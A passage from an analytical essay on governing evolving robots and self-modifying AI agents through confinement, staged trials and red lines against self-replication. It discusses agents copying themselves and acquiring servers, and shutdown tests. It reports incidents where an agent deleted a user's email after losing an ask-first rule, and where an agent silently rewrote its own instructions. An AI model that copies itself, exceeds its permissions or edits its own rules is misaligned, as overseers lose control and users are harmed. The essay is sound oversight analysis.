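- machines with such systems built in, if nobody has sold the system separately, though the outside body then assesses only that system.

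For the weeding robot, the network that tells weeds from lettuces does not ensure a safety function, so the manufacturer can assess it alone. A network that detects people and stops the arm does ensure a safety function, and it needs an outside assessment if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. If the robot instead stops whenever something presses its bumper, the safety function involves no machine learning and the manufacturer can again assess it alone. This gives companies a reason to keep the last safeguard simple, which is often good engineering, although a bumper stops the robot only after it has touched somebody.

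### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". In ordinary language the term suggests a system that keeps changing, as the weeding robot would if it retrained itself every night. But most machine-learning systems in machinery are trained before use and then stay fixed. Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers these too, because their behaviour is learned and hard to predict regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek sells testing and certification services, so it would benefit from this reading.

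Both sides have some support. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, which makes little sense for a model that never changes. On the other side, the Commission's 2021 proposal would have required outside assessment for all AI that ensures safety functions. The legislators narrowed this to machine learning, perhaps mainly to exclude software that follows rules written by hand. If they had also meant to exclude every frozen network, the category would be nearly empty, since few manufacturers let a safety function retrain itself in use.

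The purpose of the rule favours Intertek's reading, because a frozen person detector can still miss people. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer of a driverless machine that relies on such a detector could certify the machine without an outside check. But the broad reading gives manufacturers no incentive to freeze their models, although a frozen model is much easier to test. In a November 2025 summary, Baker McKenzie expected official guidance on the regulation during 2026. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a cautious manufacturer would send a frozen safety system for assessment.

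Whether a frozen detector counts as self-evolving also affects whether it is high-risk under the AI Act. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk only if it is both a safety component (or the product itself) and subject to an outside assessment under product law. If a frozen detector is not self-evolving, it needs no outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation, so it is not high-risk under the AI Act. The AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028 would then not apply to it.

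### Approving changes before they happen

When a machine keeps learning, repeating the full assessment after every update would be impractical, but ignoring the updates would make the assessment meaningless. Regulators have therefore looked for a way to approve some changes in advance.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act normally requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documents. The provider must also document how it will keep the system compliant as it changes. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 43(4).

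The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more detailed method for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorized these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and expects to retrain it for new models of scanner. Its plan would describe the intended changes, assess their benefits and risks, and set out how the company will collect the data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application, but a change that departs from the plan generally needs one.

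The main difference is that FDA staff review the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers of most systems for high-risk purposes assess their own products, so often nobody outside the company has to approve the planned changes first. The FDA also asks for the test each update must pass, whereas Article 43(4) is mostly about describing the changes. The American method therefore seems better suited to a machine that could injure someone, though it takes more of the agency's time.

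Article 43(4) may not apply to robots at all, because the amendments don't list Article 43 among the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. It also forbids changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. This rule sets a useful limit, but it doesn't specify how to test an overnight update before the robot starts work the next day.

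The test has to account for how often the system changes. Suppose the weeding robot retrains its person detector every night, and the plan allows a new version to be used if it detects a dummy in 300 trials out of 300. A version that misses 1% of people has about a 5% chance of passing. If retraining produced such a version on 60 nights in a season, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one passed. A test adequate for one annual update can therefore be too weak for nightly updates. The manufacturer would need longer tests or fewer updates.

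Neither method suits an evolving population very well. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will retrain a detector, but not the bodies that mutation will produce. It could at most set limits on how the robots may vary and test every new design within those limits.

### Reports instead of permits in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers of powerful AI models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law therefore covers some work before release, which the EU's exemption may exclude from EU rules. Huxiu's commentary notes that California also counts the computing power used to retrain a model when deciding whether the law covers it, and that an Illinois law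 lists development among the activities that trigger it. But it adds that the main disclosure duties in these laws depend on deployment.

Under the Californian law, companies must provide information but don't need a permit to test an AI agent on the open internet, whereas testing a driverless truck on a Californian road requires one from the Department of Motor Vehicles. The law's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. As passed, it includes loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is physically injured, so a break-in at another company's database would probably not qualify on that ground.

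## What ethical grounds justify confining an activity?

Whether a developer should need permission to test a driverless truck or an AI agent in the real world depends on what the developer owes to the people the test could harm. Medical ethics has dealt with a similar problem for longer than engineering has. No one can be sure what a new drug does to people until people take it.

### New machines as experiments on the public

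Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing an experimental technology into society is an experiment on society. A technology is experimental while people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power has been in use for more than fifty years, but hardly anyone has experience storing its waste, which must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, a driverless tractor might be familiar in empty vineyards but still experimental around people picking grapes.

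In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge described the problem with waiting until a technology's effects are known. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing a technology gradually and watching its effects.

Informed consent is the main protection for people in medical experiments, and the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed applying the same rule to technology. Van de Poel finds it unworkable for most technologies. A developer may be unable to identify everyone a technology could affect. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much others stood to gain. And people cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody knows yet.

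The first two objections are much weaker when a trial is confined. If a robot cannot leave a plot, the company can list everyone who will be there and ask for their consent, and anyone who refuses can stay away without stopping the trial. One ethical reason for confining a trial is therefore that it makes individual consent possible again. A system that spreads by itself enrols people whom the developer will never meet and so cannot ask.

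For everything else, van de Poel goes back to four principles of medical ethics, checks them against three codes for experiments on people (including the Nuremberg Code), and derives sixteen conditions:

| Principle | What an acceptable experiment needs |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; the ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment; risks contained as far as is reasonable; deliberate scaling up; a flexible set-up that does not lock society in; no loss of resilience |
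| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; a clear division of responsibilities |
| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; subjects who can influence the experiment at every stage; subjects who can withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable people left out, given extra protection or given a particular benefit; a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; harm that people can reverse or, failing that, compensation |

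Van de Poel's conditions do not require benefits to exceed risks, because nobody can calculate that balance for an experimental technology. Each condition holds unless there is a stronger moral reason against it, and he expects people to argue about how the conditions apply.

### A driverless tractor among lettuce pickers

Suppose a grower sends a driverless tractor into a field where twenty seasonal workers are cutting lettuce. Nobody has asked them.

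The tractor could meet most of the conditions on avoiding harm. The manufacturer may have tested it first in simulations, with dummies and in empty fields, and then started on one farm with a slow machine that has a stop button. Lock-in is easier to overlook. If the grower has already sold the old tractors and dismissed the drivers, stopping the experiment would mean losing the harvest, so the grower may be unwilling to stop.

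A test for collisions would miss some harms. Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, apply van de Poel's conditions to warehouses. Amazon introduced robots there to make jobs better and safer, but workers suffered serious injuries. The robots brought goods faster, so workers had to move and lift faster, with little time for their muscles to rest. A tractor that never needs a break could set the pace for lettuce pickers in the same way.

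The social benefit is plausible, since nobody is on the tractor if it rolls over. But the trial fails the conditions on autonomy because the pickers have not been told about the risks and have no say in how the trial runs. Permission from a public safety agency might count as democratic approval, but van de Poel asks for more, because a majority can approve sacrifices that only a minority makes.

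Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. A picker who walks out of the field loses a day's pay and perhaps the job. Hosseini and colleagues point out that employees may feel obliged to join even a voluntary scheme because they do not want to stand out. A consent form handed round among pickers would therefore be very weak evidence that they agreed freely. A real right to withdraw would probably require offering pickers work in another field at the same pay.

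The trial also does badly on justice, because the pickers take the risk while the grower keeps most of the savings. Hosseini and colleagues want employers to plan compensation before they introduce a technology. Their summary of the framework also requires approval from all relevantly affected parties, which would again give each of them a veto. A veto seems much more reasonable here than for a power station, since twenty people would be deciding about one machine in the field where they work.

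So the trial could be wrong even if the tractor is quite safe. The grower's savings are a poor reason for overriding the conditions, because the savings do not go to the people at risk. Better terms would solve most of the problem: equal pay for anyone who declines, a workers' representative who can stop the tractor, and compensation agreed in advance. The manufacturer could also start with its own engineers walking beside the tractor, since they understand the machine and stand to gain from it.

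### Precaution and what it costs

Agreement among the people in a field covers only risks that stay within that field. When an activity could do lasting damage elsewhere, governments often apply the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It holds that when damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not cite scientific uncertainty to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

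This is a fairly modest rule. A government cannot use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it does not have to ban anything, and its measures must be worth what they cost. Other versions are stricter. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A European conference on protecting the seas went further and held that a small doubt is enough to stop an activity if its worst case is serious enough.

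The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of these stronger versions, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that they give no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A grower who keeps the weeding robot out of the field still has to spray herbicide or send people to weed by hand. Both are risky, so a strong principle would forbid them too. Sunstein suggests that people tend to miss this partly because losses bother them more than missed gains and partly because they assume that nature is benign. He does not object to weak versions, and he calls the Rio wording sensible.

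In their reply to Boudry about evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues rely on the Rio wording but replace "environmental degradation" with "the potential damage", which extends the principle to human society. They accept that experts disagree about the danger, but argue that because the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes in that range. They add that nobody should be confident there is plenty of time, because AI developers are secretive and progress can accelerate itself.

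Boudry replied that the precautionary principle counts the harms of a new technology but not the benefits people lose by going without it. In Boudry's account, misplaced caution about nuclear power caused tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, left tens of thousands of people with stunted growth or blindness. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, although it prevented more clots than it caused.

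These examples are good evidence against the strong versions of the principle. They are weaker evidence against the Rio wording, since suspending a life-saving vaccine in a pandemic is hard to describe as cost-effective. But Müller and colleagues also need more than the Rio wording, because a rule against using uncertainty as an excuse does not show that regulators must act on the worst case whatever the drawbacks. Showing that would require a separate argument about catastrophes. Boudry is open to one, and cites Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle" for harms that are truly bad and irreversible.

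### When the worst case should decide

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines when it is rational to choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between an option where you either receive $100 or get shot and one where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. You might choose the first if you knew the chance of getting shot was one in ten million, but the second would look much wiser if you had no idea of the chance.

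Gardiner takes three conditions for this rule from the political philosopher John Rawls. The rule applies when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about the extra gain they would give up, and the worst outcome of the riskier option is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. This requirement addresses van de Poel's worry that thrilling but unlikely scenarios distract people from more important problems. Van de Poel's example is "grey goo", tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed all the matter on the planet.

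Releasing self-copying software that can vary seems to meet all of these conditions. Nobody can reliably estimate the damage, which could be enormous, and experiments have already shown that some models can copy themselves between weakly protected machines. An open release adds little benefit, because developers can run the same evolution in confinement and then release unchanging copies of the best result. The argument for confining evolving robots is similar, though the threat is less immediate because nobody has yet built a population of robots that reproduces.

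A driverless tractor does not meet the conditions. Engineers can measure many of its risks, an accident would be terrible but not a catastrophe for society, and farmers would gain a good deal from it. An article in the legal publication Lawfare applies maximin to AI in general and argues for regulating AI before the costs and benefits are easier to quantify. The reasoning is weaker for AI in general because people care very much about what it might do for them. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can also eliminate possible "miracles" or create new risks.

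In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes another narrow rule, for irreversible harm. When regulators do not know how likely or how large such a harm is, they should accept some loss to society from waiting in order to keep the option of preventing it later.

A simple calculation shows why reversibility matters so much. Suppose that a release would bring benefits of £1 million a year if it turned out to be harmless, and that a two-year confined trial would reliably reveal any harm. Let p be the probability that the release is harmful, and L the loss if it is. Waiting is then worthwhile if

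p × L > (1 − p) × £2 million.

If the damage would be permanent and cost £100 million, waiting is worthwhile whenever p is above about 2%. If somebody could recall the machines after £5 million of damage, p would have to be above about 29%. The threshold also depends on how likely the trial is to reveal the damage. If the chance of revealing the permanent damage is only 50%, the first threshold rises to about 4%. If the trial could not reveal it at all, waiting would achieve nothing, and the company would be right to object to the delay.

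Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. The term can also refer to losing flexibility or to losing something unique. If a tractor kills a picker, the death is irreversible, but the manufacturer can still stop every other tractor. If a line of self-copying machines establishes itself in the wild, people may lose the ability to stop further harm. Confinement is especially important when that ability could be lost. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when people die of malaria while a modified mosquito is still being tested.

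### Who answers for a design that no person made?

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists the candidates for blame: the car's designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed the car on the road, and Uber. Philosophers call a case a responsibility gap if several parties might be responsible but none seems to have had the knowledge and control that moral responsibility normally requires. Some philosophers doubt that such gaps exist.

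*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions meant to prevent them, both adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that did well at distinguishing photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. A person detector could fail in the same way. In California's tractor trial, everyone in the field had to wear a reflective vest. A detector that had learned to stop for vests would have had a perfect record there, and might then have driven into a child who wasn't wearing one. Testers would find the fault only by using a dummy without a vest.

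The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it might affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

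To meet this condition, as Kozlovski explains, the responsible person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible to intervene. Putting someone's name on a form is not enough. An activity can also meet both conditions and still be unacceptable. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it.

Evolved robots are a difficult case because nobody chose their design. Eiben and colleagues think a central reproduction facility would do much to meet the tracking condition, since its staff could check whether the emerging robots still served human interests. They think nobody can yet meet the tracing condition, because nobody understands well enough how robot evolution unfolds. They are also unsure how far the people who set up the process are responsible for its effects several generations later.

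Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether understanding a system requires someone to know its inner logic or only how it typically behaves. Requiring knowledge of the inner logic would rule out most neural networks, including many that engineers trained for a single purpose and then froze. The looser reading seems more reasonable. A shepherd can be responsible for a sheepdog without knowing any genetics, and an engineer who has thoroughly tested an evolved robot could be responsible for it in much the same way, as long as the robot does not change afterwards.

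A population that keeps evolving in the open does not meet even the looser reading. Nobody can know how the next generation typically behaves, because it does not exist yet. Whoever released the robots would still be to blame for the consequences, like the drunk driver. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame afterwards.

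Confinement can supply some of the missing understanding. An engineer may have no idea what a newly evolved robot will do but still know the limits of its possible effects if it weighs two kilograms, has no radio and cannot climb the arena wall. Someone could therefore meet the tracing condition for evolution inside an arena, and for a tested and fixed design outside it, but nobody can currently meet it for open-ended evolution outside.

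### Might an evolved robot deserve protection?

The control measures rest on the assumption that people may switch the robots off whenever they like. Eiben and colleagues say this could be wrong. The robots would be products of evolution as well as human design. They would move, consume energy and reproduce, and biologists treat reproduction as a crucial difference between living and non-living things. If people came to see the robots as a form of life, they might feel obligations towards them, as many do towards whales and dogs. Pressing a kill switch might then seem closer to killing an animal, or even a species, than to turning off a machine.

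Reproduction and evolution alone are weak grounds for moral consideration. The smallpox virus reproduced and evolved, but few people regret its eradication for the virus's sake. Boudry explains that genes have "interests" in the sense that their future numbers depend on what they do, though they feel and intend nothing. A robot lineage could have such interests even if none of the robots cared what happened to them.

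People's feelings about the robots would not be reliable evidence either. If operators spare the robots they like, selection will produce robots that seem to deserve protection whether or not they do.

The main moral question seems to be whether a robot can suffer or enjoy anything. Evolution produced that capacity in animals, so it would be rash to rule it out in robots evolved over thousands of generations. But no evidence suggests that the evolved robots built so far, which mostly crawl across a floor, have anything like it.

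Even if some robots did deserve moral consideration, most of the controls would still be justified. Closing the reproduction facility would not harm any existing robot. Switching off a robot, unlike killing a dog, can be reversed if its owner keeps the body and saves the controller. People already kill dangerous or infected animals that can certainly suffer when they have no safer way to protect others. The larger risk is that an operator hesitates in an emergency because nobody has settled when a shutdown is justified. A developer should therefore decide when it would use the switch before it builds the population, and should keep that population small.

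### Six questions to ask about any activity

These arguments suggest six criteria for deciding whether to confine an activity. They cannot be combined into a single score, because meeting one does not always make up for failing another. For example, the consent of twenty engineers would not justify releasing something that could spread to people who had never heard of it.

1. **Can the harm be reversed?** A crushed row of lettuce grows back next season, but nobody can make leaked medical records secret again. It is also worth asking whether people could still prevent further harm after the first accident.
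2. **How far can it spread?** The answer depends on the routes out, such as a road, a radio link or a network connection, and on whether the system can copy itself. If it can, the size of the first trial says little about how far the effects could eventually reach.
3. **Who is exposed, and did they agree?** Agreement counts only if people understood the risk and could refuse without losing their pay. Where nobody can identify the people at risk, a legitimate public body has to decide for them, and several countries may need a say.
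4. **Can someone stop it?** There should be a particular person who would notice the problem in time and has the authority to act. The means of stopping the system must work even if the system itself is faulty.
5. **Could simulation answer the same question?** If so, there is no good reason to expose anyone. If not, the developer should be able to name what the simulation cannot show and explain how the real trial would measure it.
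6. **What is lost by waiting?** The loss includes injuries and illnesses that the technology would have prevented, and it may fall on people far from the trial. It has to be weighed against what somebody will actually learn in the meantime.

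## Which activities belong in simulation, in confined trials and in open use?

The six criteria are easiest to apply at the extremes. A fixed robot behind a warehouse fence can hurt only people who go through the gate, while a machine that reproduces outdoors could affect people in another country who have never heard of it. Most decisions fall between these extremes and often depend on a single detail, such as whether anyone is in the field where a machine is working.

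### Eight cases

The table below applies the criteria in pairs. "Existing law" means that a law or regulator somewhere already treats the activity this way, and "published proposal" means that researchers or organisations have recommended it. "Inference" means that the placement follows from the six criteria, but no existing law or published proposal directly supports it.

| Activity | Can the harm be reversed, and how far can it spread? | Who faces the risk, and who can stop it? | What would simulation leave open, and what does waiting cost? | Placement | Basis |
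|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with fixed behaviour in a fenced warehouse | Injuries may be permanent but happen only inside the fence | Trained staff; opening the gate cuts the power | Little beyond normal installation tests; waiting costs output | Open use | Existing law (EU machinery rules) |
| Driverless tractor in an empty field | Crops regrow, soil recovers slowly; the effects stay on the farm | Wildlife, and anyone who walks in; a remote operator | Local ground and weather; drivers stay exposed to rollovers and pesticide | Open use | Existing law (California) |
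| The same tractor among workers | A death is permanent; a bad update could affect a whole fleet | Workers who may be unable to refuse; an operator on site | How real people move; growers lose savings | Confined trial | Existing law (California), with inferred terms on consent and pay |
| Home robot that goes on learning | Burns and leaked recordings are permanent; updates can reach every home | Residents, children and visitors; anyone near the off switch | Each home's layout and habits; some people wait for help they need | Open use for tested versions; simulation first for each new one | Published proposal (staged verification) |
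| Robot swarm evolving its controllers in an arena | Broken robots; nothing leaves if the radio is confined too | Researchers who chose to be there; they can cut the power | Real contact, noise and lost messages; waiting delays research | Confined trial | Inference |
| Robots built and varied at one supervised facility | Staff can collect the robots if none can reproduce elsewhere | Staff and neighbours; staff can close the facility and switch off the robots | Whether evolved bodies work; useful designs arrive later | Confined trial; a tested, fixed design may leave | Published proposal (Eiben and colleagues), with the confinement inferred |
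| Machines able to reproduce outdoors unaided | Possibly irreversible; could cross borders | The public in several countries; perhaps nobody could stop it | Long-term effects on nature; the benefits are speculative | Simulation | Inference |
| Self-modifying software agent with open network access | Stolen data stays stolen; the agent can reach any country at once | Strangers; the operator may lose control of copies | How it treats real services; users lose convenience | Simulation, in an isolated test environment | Inference, from limits proposed by Rana and Singh |

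The warehouse robot counts as in open use because its fence is a permanent part of the installation, not a barrier for a trial. The robot may still harm workers outside the fence by setting a pace that strains their backs, as happened at Amazon, but more time in simulation would not prevent that.

The tractor appears twice because the categories apply to activities rather than machines. A grower who sends it into an empty field has to follow the stricter category's rules once pickers arrive. Someone therefore has to keep checking that the field is empty, since a walker who enters it can turn an open use into an unauthorised experiment.

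The facility and the outdoor machines differ mainly in who controls reproduction. Robots from a supervised facility could work outdoors on a fenced plot, and the trial would remain confined as long as every new robot had to come from the facility. If the robots learned to build offspring from scrap, the fence would do much less to confine them. Simulating machines that reproduce outdoors is still worthwhile because it may reveal how a supposedly confined population could escape.

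The last row is the most awkward because people already use agents roughly like this. Under this placement, they would not have to give up agents altogether, since an operator could stop the agent from changing itself without approval or restrict what it can reach. Either change would make it a different case.

### Can the system become a lineage?

A regulator who wants to treat evolving systems separately first needs a way to recognise them. Rana and Singh proposed one in July 2026, in response to the PNAS paper on evolvable AI. They argue that existing rules are based mostly on a model's purpose and abilities, and so do not identify when a static system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and compete. Their assessment covers the whole system around a model, including its memory and tools.

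This wider view matters because an agent can change a great deal while its model stays the same. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent with a body revise its own instructions, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. The method can also update the underlying model mid-run, without resetting the environment.

The assessment covers five properties. The table shows them for the arena swarm and for a hypothetical software agent that keeps a company's website running, can rewrite its own instructions and has a payment card for renting servers.

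| Property | Swarm in an arena | Website agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous copying: can it start new instances by itself? | Yes, robots send each other controllers, though not new bodies | Yes, if it can install itself on a rented server |
| Heritable persistence: do changes survive into later copies? | Yes, in the stored controllers | Yes, in saved instructions, memories and tools |
| Variation: does something alter what the copies inherit? | Yes, mutation and mixing | Yes, the agent rewrites its instructions |
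| Selection: do some variants last or spread more than others? | Yes, by performance, and perhaps by staying near other robots | Yes, if the company keeps the most useful instances, or if only some can pay for their servers |
| Access to the environment: what can it affect? | The arena floor | Websites, servers, payments and other people's computers |

The swarm fully has the first four properties, yet it is much safer than the other. Simply counting the answers to the test would therefore mislead a regulator. Evolution needs the first four properties together, while access determines how much damage it can do. A laboratory can keep those four properties intact, since it wants to study them, and keep access close to zero.

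The website agent, by contrast, needs some access to do its job. Its operator could erase everything it has learned at the end of each task, which would remove heritable persistence. That would stop the agent from evolving but not from copying itself, and an agent that spreads identical copies of itself would still be dangerous.

Rana and Singh would set several conditions for releasing an agent. It could not acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. The agent would run in a sandbox, with an independent log of high-risk uses of its tools. It would also have to pass shutdown tests, specified in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in situations unlike its training. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of every change to instructions, memories,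 tools, add-on weights, merged models, reward models and settings.

Under these limits, the website agent would lose its payment card and could no longer install itself anywhere. It could still draft new instructions, but they would not run until somebody signed them. With a connection restricted to the company's own site, it could reasonably enter a confined trial.

Because it is walled in, the swarm already meets most of the limits. If the laboratory wanted to move it to a farm, each robot would have to refuse any controller that the laboratory had not signed. The robots could then no longer exchange newly evolved controllers directly, a restriction that such a fleet needs anyway.

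The proposal is a good start, but Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds and mostly provide prohibitions. For example, they set no pass mark for the shutdown tests. An agent that shuts down correctly in 300 out of 300 tests may still fail up to about 1% of the time. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for one supervised agent, but among 10,000 copies it could leave about 100 running. A usable threshold would have to be stricter when more copies are permitted.

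### Must safety come before deployment?

Open-ended systems, which keep producing new behaviour or solutions without a fixed goal, raise a similar problem even if they don't copy themselves. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) asks whether anyone can predictably control the creativity of such systems. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains more formally why testing before release is not enough.

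One definition of open-endedness requires a system to be both novel and learnable. It is novel if an observer who stops learning will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict than earlier ones. It is learnable if an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting its outputs, which excludes systems that produce only noise.

Now let R be the harm an observer expects from an output, judged by what the observer knows at the time of the test, and let ε be the highest acceptable level. Certification fails if an early output A₁ and a later output A₂ satisfy

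R(A₁) ≤ ε and R(A₂) > ε.

The test was correct about A₁, but A₁ did not represent what came later.

This can happen to any system that changes, but novelty alone does not cause it. A program that composes ever stranger music is open-ended but may never endanger anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly note that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment. They would allow more freedom in art and games, and would restrict exploration in science and robotics until oversight is adequate. What the outputs can affect therefore matters at least as much as how surprising they are, which is consistent with the comparison between the swarm and the website agent.

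The paper's examples come from OpenClaw, a widely used agent that people run with access to their own accounts. In one reported case, a user had told the agent to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost that instruction. The agent then began deleting the user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. If somebody had been reading a lineage record of the kind Rana and Singh want, it could have revealed the edit the next morning.

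Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that these agents are only partly open-ended. Two incidents are also little evidence of how often such things happen, but they do show that an instruction stored in the agent's own memory is a weak safeguard. The rule about asking first would have lasted longer if it had been set in the email program as a permission that the agent could not alter.

The paper is less clear about research. It calls in one passage for addressing the risks "before further development", but says in a reply to critics that development should not be broadly constrained. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues for pursuing safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. That seems correct for research, since nobody can test oversight on a system that does not exist. The two positions are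 compatible if developers build and study open-ended agents in confinement and prove that the safeguards work there before release.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that cooperation between agents in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer and less restricted one. This is a convincing reply to the view that groups of agents may settle into cooperation without any controls, particularly since digital organisms have so often evolved cheating and parasitism.

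### Calls to prohibit autonomous replication

The strictest placement in the table has support well beyond evolutionary biology. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, or things AI should never do. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would let an AI system copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approve and help. The rule covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross the line.

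The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. Its examples include a ban on autonomous self-replication, but the organisers endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They report workshops and diplomatic meetings so far, but no agreement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists loss of control as one of seven areas for red lines, but notes that participants did not all agree on its specific proposals.

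The reasons for a prohibition are much the same as those for confining machines that reproduce outdoors. The harm could be irreversible, and it could cross any border. The proposals differ on whether to ban an ability or an action. IDAIS wants no system to be able to copy itself unaided, and the example in the Global Call would prohibit developing systems that can. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead describes a line that a system crosses by "engaging in unauthorized self-replication".

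A ban on the ability to self-replicate might outlaw downloadable models that have already copied themselves in experiments, although nobody can recall them. It could also stop developers from testing for the danger, because they might have to break the law to find out whether a model can replicate. A ban on letting a system replicate outside an isolated test environment would avoid both problems. But it would come too late if a model copied itself unexpectedly, so developers would still have to test for the ability before release.

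Boudry, who also supports a ban on release, thinks it would be very hard to predict which kinds of feral AI might cause trouble, or to block every route to them. This is a good reason to base the rule on reproduction rather than on a list of dangerous designs, which would always be incomplete.

By autumn 2026 the debate had widened from copying to include self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to limit self-improvement. Days later, Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state by calling for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies*.

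Members of the US Congress have gone further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous outright. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it might reach models that a company runs only internally.

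Khanna's plan is closer to the step-by-step principle than a permanent ban is, because evidence about safeguards could eventually lift its ban. All such bans depend on a definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the Sanders bill would prohibit. Self-improvement is also hard to define, since an agent that saves a note about a mistake has arguably improved itself. Rana and Singh's questions are more useful than a single label, because they separate an agent that keeps notes from one that also copies itself and reaches other people's computers.

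### Results that need real hardware

Researchers may object that simulation cannot replace evolution on real robots, which does not depend on an accurate simulator and can make use of friction, noise and damage that nobody thought to model. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes real robots with two copies of each gene that "die", are reborn and breed in a changing landscape, and suggests that such work might help explain how sexual reproduction began.

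The objection is right about simulation, but it mostly supports confined trials, since an arena has real friction. The breeding robots also do not need to reproduce unaided, because researchers in this field design the replicator by hand. The evolutionary questions concern inheritance and selection, which a laboratory can study while a person or a server controls every birth.

Lehman warns that evolution on physical robots lacks the protection of simulation, so it may need expensive supervision. Researchers have usually reduced the danger by making the real test area as bare as the simulated one and running a single, closely watched transfer. This is safe, but it removes much of what makes the real world informative. A better trial would add difficulties gradually, such as mud, then obstacles, then a moving dummy.

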